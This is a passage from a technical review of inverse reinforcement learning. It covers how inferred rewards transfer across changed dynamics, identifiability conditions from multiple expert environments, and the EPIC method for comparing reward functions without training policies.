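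To test the rewards, the researchers trained new policies in environments whose gravity changed between episodes, across 20 values from 5.3 to 18.0 (Earth's is 9.8). They measured how often the return under the inferred reward and the true return moved in the same direction after a policy update. A reward unrelated to the true one would agree with it about half the time.

| Task | DARL | AIRL, states only | AIRL, states and actions | GAIL with stored past behaviour |
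|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Walker | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.74 |

Policies retrained on DARL's reward also came close to the oracle, while those retrained on the other rewards did badly. This is good evidence for DARL as a whole under changed gravity. It is weaker evidence against state-only rewards, because AIRL's reward came from only its final discriminator, while DARL's averaged 100 discriminators. The comparison doesn't include a state-only AIRL ensemble, which could show how much of DARL's advantage comes from averaging alone.

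### Better optimisers and worse rewards

AIRL's critics have also reported that it imitates poorly and its rewards transfer badly. Zhang and colleagues replied in 2024 that these problems call for different optimisers. They compared soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and adds an entropy bonus, with PPO, which in its standard form does neither. On four simulated robots, AIRL with SAC learned faster than AIRL with PPO and came close to the expert's performance.

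The ranking was different when they froze the rewards inferred with each optimiser and retrained policies on them in four changed environments: two mazes with different walls, an ant with disabled legs and an ant with legs twice as long. Rewards inferred with SAC transferred poorly, whichever optimiser trained the new policy. Inferring the reward with PPO and retraining with SAC worked best, and came close to the oracle. Retraining with PPO on the same PPO reward usually gave worse results, so a low score there would have reflected the optimiser more than the reward.

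They also retrained on six versions of each reward, saved during the last million steps of inference, and all of them worked. This makes it unlikely that they had picked a lucky moment to stop inference. The versions appear to come from a single inference run in each source environment, so the test doesn't show how much rewards vary between runs. That variation was a serious problem for Gleave and colleagues in 2020.

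Their explanation for SAC's failure is less convincing than the experiments. They prove that a reward inferred with SAC contains an extra term that depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the source dynamics. But the proof assumes that the expert maximises reward without an entropy bonus, while the policy trained on the inferred reward maximises it with one. If both have the same bonus, as AIRL assumes, the extra term cancels.

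A simpler explanation may be that SAC counts the entropy bonus twice. AIRL's training signal, f − log π, already includes the bonus, and SAC adds it again. When the policy matches the expert, the signal is zero everywhere, and SAC's extra bonus pushes the policy towards random behaviour. The discriminator and the policy then can't converge to the point the recovery theorem requires. Training SAC on f alone could test this explanation.

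### Ships, hexagons and results from 2026

In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) ran the retraining test on rewards inferred from real ships. They used 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, divided the sea into hexagons about 7 kilometres wide, and measured how often new PPO policies reached held-out destinations. Nobody knows the true reward of the ships' operators, so reaching the destination is used as a proxy.

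This environment suits AIRL's theory because its dynamics are deterministic and its states are linked even if a ship never stays in place. Three hexagons that meet at a corner are all neighbours, so the map's cells can't alternate between two colours as a chessboard's squares do.

The table shows the success of retraining and the fit to the actions of ships the learner had not seen. Fit is the average log-probability per action, so values closer to zero are better.

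| Inferred reward or signal | Fit | New policy reaches its destination |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only g | −1.43 | 81% |
| GAIL's discriminator signal | −1.38 | 62% |
| AIRL without the split, on states and actions | −1.49 | 59% |
| Original meta-IRL (separate preferences for each ship) | −1.29 | 35% |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL, linear reward | −1.76 | 18% |
| Random policy | −1.90 | 9% |

The state-only reward did best in retraining, although two others fitted the data better. The best-fitting reward was unreliable, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points over three random seeds. New policies trained on the linear reward reached up to 39% of destinations early in training, then got worse as they learned to loiter in high-reward areas.

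Judging a reward by its imitation policy could also lead an engineer to discard a useful reward. In a reimplementation of the method with separate preferences for each ship, the imitation policy reached only 4% of destinations, but new policies trained on the inferred reward reached 59%.

The gap between 81% and 59% is the best recent evidence for AIRL's split form, but it isn't evidence that the split removes the source dynamics, because only the destinations changed. The version without the split also left the π(a | s) term out of its discriminator, so the restriction to states may not account for the whole gap.

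*ConTraIRL* (2026) changes the dynamics and the goals together, and tests whether an inferred reward works in combinations that the full demonstrations didn't cover. Its method rewards behaviour for resembling the expert's in a learned representation, instead of using AIRL's discriminator. The learner also receives a few expert states from each target environment, labelled by phase of the task, and trains on all the environments at once. This suits an engineer who can collect a little data where a robot will work. To measure how well a reward learned only in the source environments transfers, an experimenter would have to repeat the test without those target states.

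## Inferring rewards from several environments, and what theory guarantees

AIRL keeps the source dynamics out of the inferred reward by making the reward depend only on the state. Demonstrations from several environments can do the same without this restriction, because a wrong reward that explains the expert's behaviour under one set of dynamics usually fails to explain it under another.

### What a second environment adds

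Suppose an expert maximises its return plus an entropy bonus with weight β. As *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows, its reward must then have the form

R(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s') | s, a],

where π is the expert's policy and V(s) is the value of state s. Demonstrations reveal π and the dynamics but not V, and every choice of V gives a reward that produces exactly the same policy. In a world with n states, n numbers therefore remain unknown however long the learner watches.

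If an expert with the same reward also acts in a second environment, the learner gets a second expression for R and can equate the two:

β log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s')] = β log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s')].

This holds for every state and action, so k actions give nk equations for the 2n unknown values.

An example with two states, X and Y, shows how the equations remove the ambiguity. The agent can stay or move, and γ is 0.9. In the reliable environment, both actions always work. In the slippery one, each action has the opposite effect 20% of the time. Raising V(X) by 10 and leaving V(Y) alone changes the reward in each environment as follows, without changing the expert's policy there.

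| Reward for | Hidden change, reliable environment | Hidden change, slippery environment |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in X | +1 | +2.8 |
| Moving from X | +10 | +8.2 |
| Staying in Y | 0 | −1.8 |
| Moving from Y | −9 | −7.2 |

Adding any multiple of an environment's column to the four rewards, plus the same constant to each, does not change the demonstrations from that environment. In the reliable column, the entry for moving from X is 9 higher than the entry for staying in X, which is 1 higher than the entry for staying in Y. In the slippery column, those gaps are 5.4 and 4.6. The ratio of the gaps differs between the columns, so demonstrations from both environments determine the reward up to a constant.

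### The rank condition

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a test that needs only the dynamics and the discounts. An experimenter can therefore run it before collecting any demonstrations. For each action a, let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments. The experimenter forms the block

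[ I − γ₁T₁ₐ   I − γ₂T₂ₐ ]

for each action and stacks the blocks into one matrix. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank is the number of independent equations. It can't reach 2n, because adding a constant to the reward never changes the policy. In the two-state world the rank is 3, so the test passes.

The test fails if the two states are wet and dry weather and the actions are walking and taking the bus. Suppose the weather usually persists from day to day in one environment and changes at random in the other. Neither action affects the weather, so the blocks for the two actions are identical and the rank is at most 2. The agent can't do anything to get more dry days, so its choices don't show how much it likes them. Rolland and colleagues prove that the same problem arises with any variable that depends only on its own past,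 however many experts the learner observes.

Experts with different discounts can be enough to determine the reward, even if they share the same dynamics. In the reliable two-state environment, a patient expert and an impatient one are enough. On the chessboard where the agent has to move at every step, they aren't, because the bonus on white squares doesn't affect either expert's choices.

In the 2022 experiments, all 100 pairs of randomly generated dynamics with 18 states and five actions passed the test. So did a pair of 10-by-10 grids that differed only in how often the agent moved at random, 40% of the time in one and 20% in the other.

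### Harmless ambiguity

A reward that the data don't fully determine can still transfer to a particular target. In the weather example, the agent's liking for dry days remains unknown, but this makes no difference in any target where the agent still can't influence the weather.

Rolland's group show that every reward fitting the two source experts produces an optimal policy in the target if and only if watching an expert in the target would reveal nothing more about the reward. Equivalently, adding the target's equations to the system must raise its rank by exactly n.

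One experiment used a grid where wind pushes the agent an extra step in one of four directions. The agent can't control the wind, so no number of experts can determine the reward. After demonstrations under four wind patterns, further experts added no information, but a policy trained on the inferred reward was still optimal under a wind pattern the learner had not seen.

They found the same in an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states, full identification requires a rank of 799. The two source environments gave a rank of only 552, but the condition for transfer still held for a target environment with far more volatile productivity. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), the behavior of the same two experts was enough to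 identify the weights exactly.

### How different the environments need to be

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. Suppose actions in the slippery environment misfire only 1% of the time. The rank is still 3, so the condition holds. Suppose also that β is 1 and that the expert stays in X exactly half the time in the reliable environment, but the learner estimates 50.5%, a typical sampling error after 10,000 decisions. Even if every other estimate is exact, the inferred difference in value between X and Y will be wrong by 0.56. With a 20% misfire rate, the same sampling error makes it wrong by only 0.03.

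Errors in the estimated dynamics matter too. Rolland and colleagues provide a stricter test for this case, based on the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix, which measures how close the matrix is to failing the rank condition. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the true dynamics are certain to pass when this value exceeds

ε √(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂).

In the two-state world, an estimated misfire rate of 1% meets this standard only if it is accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points. The stricter test does not protect against errors in the estimated policies.

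*Towards the transferability of rewards recovered via regularized inverse reinforcement learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) measures how different two environments are by the principal angles between the sets of reward changes that behavior in each one does not reveal. In the two-state world, ignoring constants, each set is a line through the origin, and the principal angle is the ordinary angle θ between the lines.

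With finite data, the learner can rule out an error in the reward only if the error lies far enough from at least one of the lines. If it can't rule out errors within a distance δ of both lines, the remaining error can be as large as δ/sin(θ/2), which grows as the angle θ between the lines shrinks.

| Misfire rate in the slippery environment | Angle | Largest remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0° | Unlimited |
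| 1% | 0.6° | 199δ |
| 20% | 14° | 8.4δ |
| 50% | 42° | 2.8δ |
| 100% | 84° | 1.5δ |

The most useful second environment in the table is the one where each action always does the opposite of what it did before. It is more informative than one where actions have random effects.

According to Villin and colleagues' summary of the 2024 work, a reward inferred from a single environment is guaranteed to transfer to targets that depend on largely the same parts of the reward that the source reveals. Demonstrations from as few as two sufficiently different environments remove this restriction. The guarantee assumes that the expert has an entropy bonus and that the dynamics are ergodic, which means roughly that the agent keeps returning to every part of the environment, so the data cover all of it. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the weather example, the inferred reward transfers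 to many targets even though the two sources hide exactly the same changes.

### Choosing where to collect demonstrations

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh studied a learner that can observe an agent in any chosen environment. They showed that such a learner can identify a reward on d states to within ε using on the order of log(d/ε) environments, so halving ε takes only a fixed number of extra environments. They also gave a greedy method for learners with a limited choice of environments.

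In 2026, Villin and colleagues studied the more practical problem of choosing environments from a fixed list. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction, for example, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their method starts with a warm-up that visits the available environments in turn until the learner has a rough estimate of the weights.

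The learner then calculates how much information each environment would provide, which depends on how much the best policy there changes when each part of the reward changes slightly. It compares this with the information it has already gathered, requests demonstrations where they would add the most information, updates the reward and repeats.

The main theorem bounds the worst shortfall in return over all the environments on the list. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the shortfall is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most proportional to

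d* d_U / (nm),

where d_U is the number of dimensions of the reward that the listed environments can reveal between them, and d* measures how noisy the demonstrations are relative to the information they carry. Halving the bound therefore takes about twice as many demonstrations. The theorem requires the warm-up to use no more than half of the rounds, and it limits how many demonstrations the learner can usefully collect in each round.

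The length of the list of environments affects the warm-up but not this rate. If the learner kept visiting the environments in turn, the analysis would replace d_U with the number of environments, which is worse when the list is long and most of the environments give the same information.

The researchers tested the method on lists of ten random environments. In uniform lists, the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, while mixed lists contained both similar and unusual ones. The table gives the worst-case shortfall, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 unseen targets after 100 demonstrations. Environment design is an earlier method by Buening and colleagues that searches for environments where the current reward estimate is likely to do worst.

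| How the learner chose environments | Uniform list | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|
| By information, without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| By information, after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the uniform lists, most of the benefit came from using several environments, and it hardly mattered how the learner chose them. In the mixed lists, choosing by information cut the shortfall by about a third compared with visiting each environment in turn, and the learner concentrated on the most typical environments and the most unusual one.

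The theorem doesn't explain this advantage. It favours active selection only when the list has more environments than the reward has identifiable dimensions, and this experiment used only ten environments, with 20 states and five actions. The theorem also doesn't cover the version that did best, which had no warm-up. With a list of 100 mazes, that version needed only 20 demonstrations to match the result of visiting the mazes in turn for 100 demonstrations. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60.

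An engineer with a simulator and an expensive demonstrator has good reason to try this method. However, the evidence for it comes only from small environments, and the researchers leave neural-network rewards to future work.

### Using the target environment during inference

If the engineer already knows where the reward will be used, data from that environment can help. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the learner has expert demonstrations from the source environment and records of what happens in the target environment. The target records need not come from an expert or include rewards.

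With only one source, the learner needs n more numbers to determine the reward. Hao's group supplies them by assuming that the average reward in each state is known for one policy, such as always giving a patient no treatment. In the reliable two-state environment, for instance, knowing the true reward for staying in each state rules out every hidden change in the table. If the assumed rewards are wrong, the inferred reward may explain the source perfectly but fail in the target.

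The usual, modular approach first estimates the reward from the source and then solves the target problem as if that reward were exact. Hao and colleagues compare it with a coupled approach, which solves the source and target equations as a single minimax problem. The coupled solution corrects the target equation for any error left in the source equation.

A simplified example shows the effect of the correction. Suppose a source value q should satisfy q = 1 + 0.9q, which gives q = 10, but the optimiser stops at 9. The right-hand side is then 9.1, so the error is 0.1. The modular approach passes 9 on to the target problem, while the coupled approach first adds 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 to recover the correct value of 10.

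This removes the direct effect of an imperfect fit, but not the effect of errors in the estimated source dynamics. The regret guarantees for both approaches also require that the learner's models can represent the true values and that the data cover the situations that matter in the target. Both bounds shrink only with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving either one takes 16 times as much data.

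Hao's group tested both approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight treatment combinations. They changed the dynamics, the discount and the weight of the entropy bonus between source and target. With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, the coupled approach reduced the mean squared error in the estimated values of target states from 83.4 to 6.7.

Regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. The two approaches chose almost the same actions, so the coupled approach mainly improved predictions of how well those actions would turn out. This helps someone who has to forecast outcomes but makes little difference to someone who only needs a policy.

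Better results in the target don't necessarily mean a more accurate reward either. A variant that starts from the modular solution and learns a joint correction reduced the error in target values about as much as the coupled approach, but its mean squared error in the reward itself was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the modular approach.

### Rewards that hold across groups of demonstrations

Standard methods pool all the demonstrations, so a reward that explains only the largest group can still fit the data well overall. If most experts take the same route to a goal, the learner may reward the route instead of the goal. In 2024, Ovinnikov and colleagues proposed a penalty for such rewards. It is based on causal invariance, the principle that a true cause should have the same relationship with its effect in every group.

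The method penalises a reward model if multiplying its output by some number w other than 1 would fit a group of demonstrations better, which means the reward's scale is too large or too small for that group. The penalty is the squared slope of each group's loss with respect to w, measured at w = 1 and summed over the groups. In a small grid where three groups of experts, very unequal in size, took different routes, the standard method overfitted the recorded routes, while the reward learned with the penalty took all three routes into account.

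The researchers then inferred rewards for five simulated robots from ten demonstrations each, and trained new policies for a million steps in environments where they had randomly changed the robots' body mass. The table gives the mean true returns over five random seeds for rewards inferred with AIRL. The smoothness penalty discourages sudden changes in the reward and does not use the groups.

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
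|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty improved on the unpenalised reward for every robot, and did so with two other adversarial methods too. But the smoothness penalty achieved most of the same gain for Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah, so much of the benefit for those robots may come from constraining the reward model in general. The evidence for invariance itself is stronger for Ant and Humanoid, although Ant's returns varied widely between runs. The researchers chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot, and they describe the lack of an automatic way to set it as the method's main limitation.

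The groups could in principle come from different dynamics, but in the robot experiments they differed only in the random noise added to the expert's actions. The learner therefore saw demonstrations from only one set of dynamics. The results show that the penalty can make a reward more useful on an altered body, but the identification theorems do not apply to these experiments.

### Experts who do not fit the model

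The rank condition and the 2026 guarantees assume an expert who maximises return plus an entropy bonus. If an expert never makes a mistake, some actions have probability zero, so log π is infinite for those actions and the equations can't be used. Rolland and colleagues extend their results to a wider class of bonuses but leave open whether any of these describes people well.

A wrong assumption about the weight of the bonus is sometimes harmless. If the learner assumes a weight of 1 but the true weight is 2 in both environments, it infers half of the true reward, and a policy retrained with a weight of 1 then behaves as the expert would. The wrong assumption does cause errors if the expert takes more care in one environment than in the other, because the learner attributes the difference to the reward. Villin's group show that, for their own method, an expert who departs from the model adds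 an error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is.

Additional experts can reveal a wrong assumption. In the three-action world of Yao and colleagues, two experts were not enough to show which discounts were right. With three, only the true discounts allowed any reward to fit, and the same held in two other small worlds. This check used exact policies. With estimated policies, the equations will never agree perfectly, so the experimenter has to decide how much disagreement to accept.

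Some violations leave no sign in the equations. Suppose an agent learns in the reliable environment, then acts in the slippery one without adapting. Its policy is the same in both, so the log π terms cancel:

V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s')] = V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s')].

In environments that pass the rank test, only constant values satisfy this equation. The learner therefore infers the reward β log π(a | s) plus a constant, which is higher for actions the agent already tends to take. This solution is unique and fits all the data perfectly, but it doesn't reveal what the agent learned to pursue. A policy retrained on it only copies the old one, as with AIRL's unrestricted f. To recover what the agent learned to pursue, the experimenter has to let it adapt to each environment before recording its behaviour.

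## Comparing rewards without training a policy

Training a new policy is a slow way to evaluate an inferred reward. Gleave and colleagues (2020) timed it on a toy task in which a point moves along a line. Training one policy took 16 minutes, and training three for each of five rewards took over four hours. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that trial-and-error learning may also be unsafe in healthcare or driverless cars. The result of the evaluation also depends on the optimiser and the environment tested.

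Gleave's group proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which measures the distance between two reward functions directly, from the rewards they give to the same transitions. The distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposed ones. A quick version took 17 seconds to make all 25 comparisons among the same five rewards, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.023.

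### A reward to compare with

Measuring a distance requires a second reward function to compare with the inferred one. In a benchmark, this is the true reward. For other settings, Gleave and colleagues suggest a proxy, such as a reward model trained on many more human judgements than the model being tested.

EPIC is a pseudometric, so by the triangle inequality, the distance from the inferred reward to the true one is at most the distance from the inferred reward to the proxy plus the distance from the proxy to the true reward. If those two distances are 0.10 and 0.05, the inferred reward is at most 0.15 from the true one. This helps when the true reward exists but querying it takes a lot of resources, because the experimenter can check the proxy against it once and then compare inferred rewards with the proxy. The experimenter can't verify the 0.05 if nobody can query the true reward.

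An engineer with a trusted reference reward could often train on it directly, without inferring another. The direct distance between an inferred reward and a reference is therefore mainly useful for evaluating inference methods.

An experimenter who has no reference reward can still measure the distances between several inferred rewards and see which ones cluster together. Gleave and colleagues argue that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct, because several methods arrived at a similar answer. This agreement is weak evidence if all the methods used the same demonstrations, since they may share errors that the demonstrations don't rule out.

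### Removing the shaping

A useful distance has to ignore potential shaping and positive scaling, since neither changes the best policy. EPIC removes the shaping first, by replacing each reward with its canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

Here S and S' are random states drawn independently from the same distribution, and A is a random action. The formula is easier to read with one abbreviation. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving s by a random action and arriving in a random state, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states. Then

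C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γm̄.

The canonical form is thus the original reward plus potential shaping, with m as the potential, minus a constant. It has the same optimal policies as the original.

Suppose someone shapes R with a potential Φ whose average over states is Φ̄. The table shows what this adds to each term.

| Term | Added by the shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
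| γm(s') | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s') |
| −m(s) | Φ(s) − γΦ̄ |
| −γm̄ | γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ |

The second term cancels the potential of the next state, the third cancels the potential of the current state, and the last removes the constants left over. The sum is zero, so every shaped version of a reward has the same canonical form. The cancellation works only if S and S' have the same distribution, because the average of Φ must be the same over both.

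Gleave and colleagues deliberately left the environment's dynamics out of the formula, because a transition that is impossible in the source environment may be possible in the target.

### From canonical rewards to a distance

The second step compares the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution, which is a set of transitions with weights. EPIC computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two rewards on those transitions and converts it to the Pearson distance:

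D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, no correlation gives 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change ρ, so it doesn't change the distance. Because of the square root, a small distance requires a high correlation, and a distance of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98.

In an example world with two rooms, X and Y, the true reward is 1 whenever a step ends in Y. The shaped reward adds a shaping term based on a potential of 10 in Y and 0 in X, with γ = 0.9. A third reward gives 1 for changing rooms. All four transitions have equal weight.

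| Transition | True | Shaped | Changing rooms | Canonical true | Canonical shaped | Canonical changing rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | −10 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

For the shaped reward, m(X) is (0 + 10)/2 = 5, m(Y) is (−10 + 0)/2 = −5, and m̄ is 0. The canonical reward for going from X to Y is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 = 0.5, the same as for the true reward.

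The shaped reward differs from the true one, but the two are equivalent and the EPIC distance between them is 0. Without the canonical step, their Pearson distance would be 0.38. The reward for changing rooms differs from the true reward in only two entries, by 1 each, but their canonical versions agree on two transitions and disagree on the other two, so the correlation is 0 and the EPIC distance is 0.71. An agent trained on the reward for changing rooms walks back and forth forever, while the best behavior under the true reward is to stay in Y.

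### Two rewards that agree until the floor is slippery

Gleave and colleagues illustrate what EPIC can detect with two hand-written rewards, Path and Cliff, for a 3-by-3 grid. If every move succeeds, both rewards have the same optimal policy, so a retraining test in that grid could not distinguish them. If the agent sometimes slips in the wrong direction, the best policy for Cliff is to walk along the top row instead of the middle one, taking a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling off a cliff, which carries a penalty of 4.

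The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. The calculation involved no simulated slips. The coverage distribution gave equal weight to every action in every cell, so it included moves that an agent that never slips would not make under the best policy.

The figure of 0.27 shows that the rewards are not equivalent. It doesn't show that slipping is the change that separates them, or how much return a policy trained on the wrong reward would lose.

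### How much regret a distance allows

A theorem in the 2020 paper limits that loss. If D is the EPIC distance between the true reward R and the inferred reward, the regret of the best policy for the inferred reward is at most

16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ).

The size of the true reward, ‖R‖₂, is its root mean square over the coverage distribution. K measures how well that distribution covers the two optimal policies, one for each reward. At every time step, the probability that either policy makes a given transition must be no more than K times the transition's weight in the coverage distribution.

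The constant 16 is the product of three factors. The first is 2, because the returns of both policies can be misjudged. The second is also 2, because the Pearson distance is half the ordinary distance between the two canonical rewards after both are scaled to the same size. The third is 4, because the canonical reward can be up to four times as large as the original.

The dynamics affect the bound only through K, so the bound applies to untested environments too, provided that the coverage distribution includes the transitions the two policies make there. The bound also guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does. Gleave and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous environments where rewards change smoothly.

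As a number, however, the bound is extremely loose. Take a 3-by-3 grid with five actions, a discount of 0.99, and rewards between −1 and 1 with a root mean square of 1. No policy can have a regret above 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200. With uniform coverage of all 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 transitions, K can be as large as 405. For a distance of 0.27, the bound is then

16 × 405 × 1 × 0.27/0.01 ≈ 175,000,

which is 875 times the largest regret possible. The bound drops below 200 only when the distance is under 0.0003, which requires a correlation above 0.9999998.

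Leaving out impossible transitions lowers the bound. If the coverage includes only the 45 moves that are possible when no move fails, K is at most 45 and the bound is about 19,400, still nearly 100 times too high. This version also has a weaker theoretical basis, because canonicalising with one distribution and comparing with another breaks some of the results, as Skalse and colleagues note. Even with perfect coverage (K = 1), the bound would be informative only for distances below 0.125.

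The bound is only an upper bound on regret, so a large distance doesn't imply a large regret. For example, in an environment where the agent's actions have no effect, optimizing any reward leads to zero regret. The practical case for EPIC therefore depends on how well it predicts regret in experiments.

### Two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues had no established method to compare EPIC with, so they built two. One of them, episode return correlation, is the Pearson distance between the returns that two reward functions give to the same episodes. Earlier researchers had drawn scatter plots of such returns, and this measure summarizes the plot as a single number.

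Return correlation fails when episodes start in different places, because shaping lowers each episode's return by the potential of its first state. Suppose two episodes start in X and two in Y, and each pair has true returns of 1 and 2. Shaping with a potential of 10 in X and 0 in Y changes the four returns to −9, −8, 1 and 2. Their correlation with the original returns is only 0.10, which gives a distance of 0.67 between two equivalent rewards. The same fault appeared in the task with the point on a line, where the start was random and the distance between a reward for being near the centre and a shaped version of it was 0.56.

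Return correlation can be informative when shaping isn't an issue. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the EPIC distance between rewards for running and rewards for backflips was about 0.71 in every case. Return correlation gave smaller distances when both rewards favoured the same direction, which is a real similarity that EPIC did not capture.

The other baseline, nearest point in the equivalence class, searches every permitted scaling and shaping of one reward for the version closest to the other. The distance between them depends on how large the second reward is, so the method divides it by the distance that a reward of zero everywhere would have.

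This measure can depend on the order of the rewards. For example, an environment might have two states, where the agent can never leave the one it starts in. One reward gives 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, and another gives 1 in both. Without discounting, shaping has no effect because the agent never moves, so only scaling matters. If distance is the average absolute difference, the first reward is 0.5 from the second, but the second is 1 from the first.

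The larger problem is finding the closest version. Outside small grids, this requires training a neural network to represent the potential, which introduces the optimiser errors that a direct distance was supposed to avoid. The 25 comparisons took more than eight hours, twice as long as training the policies. The confidence intervals were up to 0.32 wide, and the measured distance between one pair of equivalent rewards was 0.58.

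### Distances in the maze

The main test used the maze with the movable wall and the same rewards on which Gleave and colleagues retrained policies. They measured each reward's distance from the true one with three coverage distributions, all recorded in the source maze. The first came from a random policy, the second from an expert, and the third from a mixture that had a 5% chance of switching between the two policies at each step of an episode. The table gives EPIC distances multiplied by 1,000.

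| Reward | Random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, compared with itself | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 |
| AIRL, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 |

Under mixed coverage, the distances separate the useful rewards from the useless ones, even for the maze with the moved wall, which was not used to calculate them. In that maze, the regression and preference rewards, with distances below 60, produced policies as good as the oracle's. The other three rewards, with distances above 390, produced policies at least 16 points worse.

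The distances were a less reliable guide to policy scores within each group. The preference reward was twice as far from the true reward as the regression reward, but its policies scored slightly higher in the target maze. The mirage reward was slightly closer than the state-only AIRL reward, but its policies scored about six points lower. Results from five rewards in one pair of mazes can support a rough threshold, but they can't show that a distance of 0.2 is twice as bad as one of 0.1.

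A distance of 0.894 corresponds to a correlation of −0.60, so on the mixed coverage the state-action AIRL reward tended to be high where the true reward was low. Comparing the rewards directly shows that the reward itself was at fault, which the poor returns of the retrained policies could only suggest.

Gleave and colleagues also measured distance and regret repeatedly during reward learning, and the two tracked each other closely. In a broader test in 2023, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, so a linear fit on distance would account for about 60% of the variation in regret. But those rewards were random, and the errors in an inferred reward may follow a different pattern.

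Across the three coverage distributions, the EPIC distance for each of the four inferred rewards changed by less than a factor of two, and their order stayed the same. The baselines were much more sensitive to coverage. By the nearest-point measure, the state-only AIRL reward was 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward under random coverage, but only twice as far under expert coverage. For return correlation, the ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5.

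### The mirage reward

The last row of the table shows EPIC failing badly on the mirage reward, which Gleave's group designed to defeat distance measures by overvaluing one spot beyond the wall. Under expert coverage, its distance from the true reward is 0.05, the same as the true reward's distance from itself. Under random coverage, its distance is 17.0, smaller than any inferred reward's, although policies trained on the mirage reward fail.

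The expert never comes near that spot, and a random policy rarely gets round the wall. In the mixture, the expert's actions often take the agent round the wall, and the random actions then lead it away from the goal and sometimes to the spot. These visits raise the distance to 397. Pooling separate expert and random episodes would not have had this effect, because neither kind reaches the spot often enough.

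Under random coverage, the confidence intervals for the four inferred rewards extend less than 1% either side of the estimate. The interval for the mirage reward runs from 3.5 to 35.2, because the estimate depends on the few samples that happened to land near the spot. An unusually wide interval is therefore a reason to collect broader coverage. Under expert coverage, the mirage reward's interval runs only from 0.02 to 0.09, so its width doesn't show that broader coverage is needed.

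Gleave and colleagues point out that retraining also evaluates a reward only on the transitions that occur during the test. But training tends to lead a policy to transitions that the inferred reward rates too highly, whereas a correlation averages over whatever the experimenter sampled. Suppose the coverage consists of 1,000 equally weighted transitions, and an inferred reward is correct on all but one of them, where it is three standard deviations too high. Ignoring the canonical step, the distance is only 0.047, which falls between the distances for the regression and preference rewards in the maze. Suppose also that the true reward for that transition is average, that no other reward is more than two standard deviations above average, and that the agent can repeat the transition. The best policy for the inferred reward will then do nothing but repeat it.

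Including transitions from a policy trained on the inferred reward would fix this. It would also tighten the regret bound, which is tightest when the coverage resembles the behaviour of the two optimal policies. But training that policy is already most of the work of a retraining test.

### Choosing the coverage

The 2020 study generally recommends a distribution that covers every plausible transition and few impossible ones. It also tested four distributions that deliberately ignore this advice. One came from a random policy confined to a tiny square away from the goal, and another from a policy that heads for the opposite corner. The other two paired unrelated states, as if the agent could teleport.

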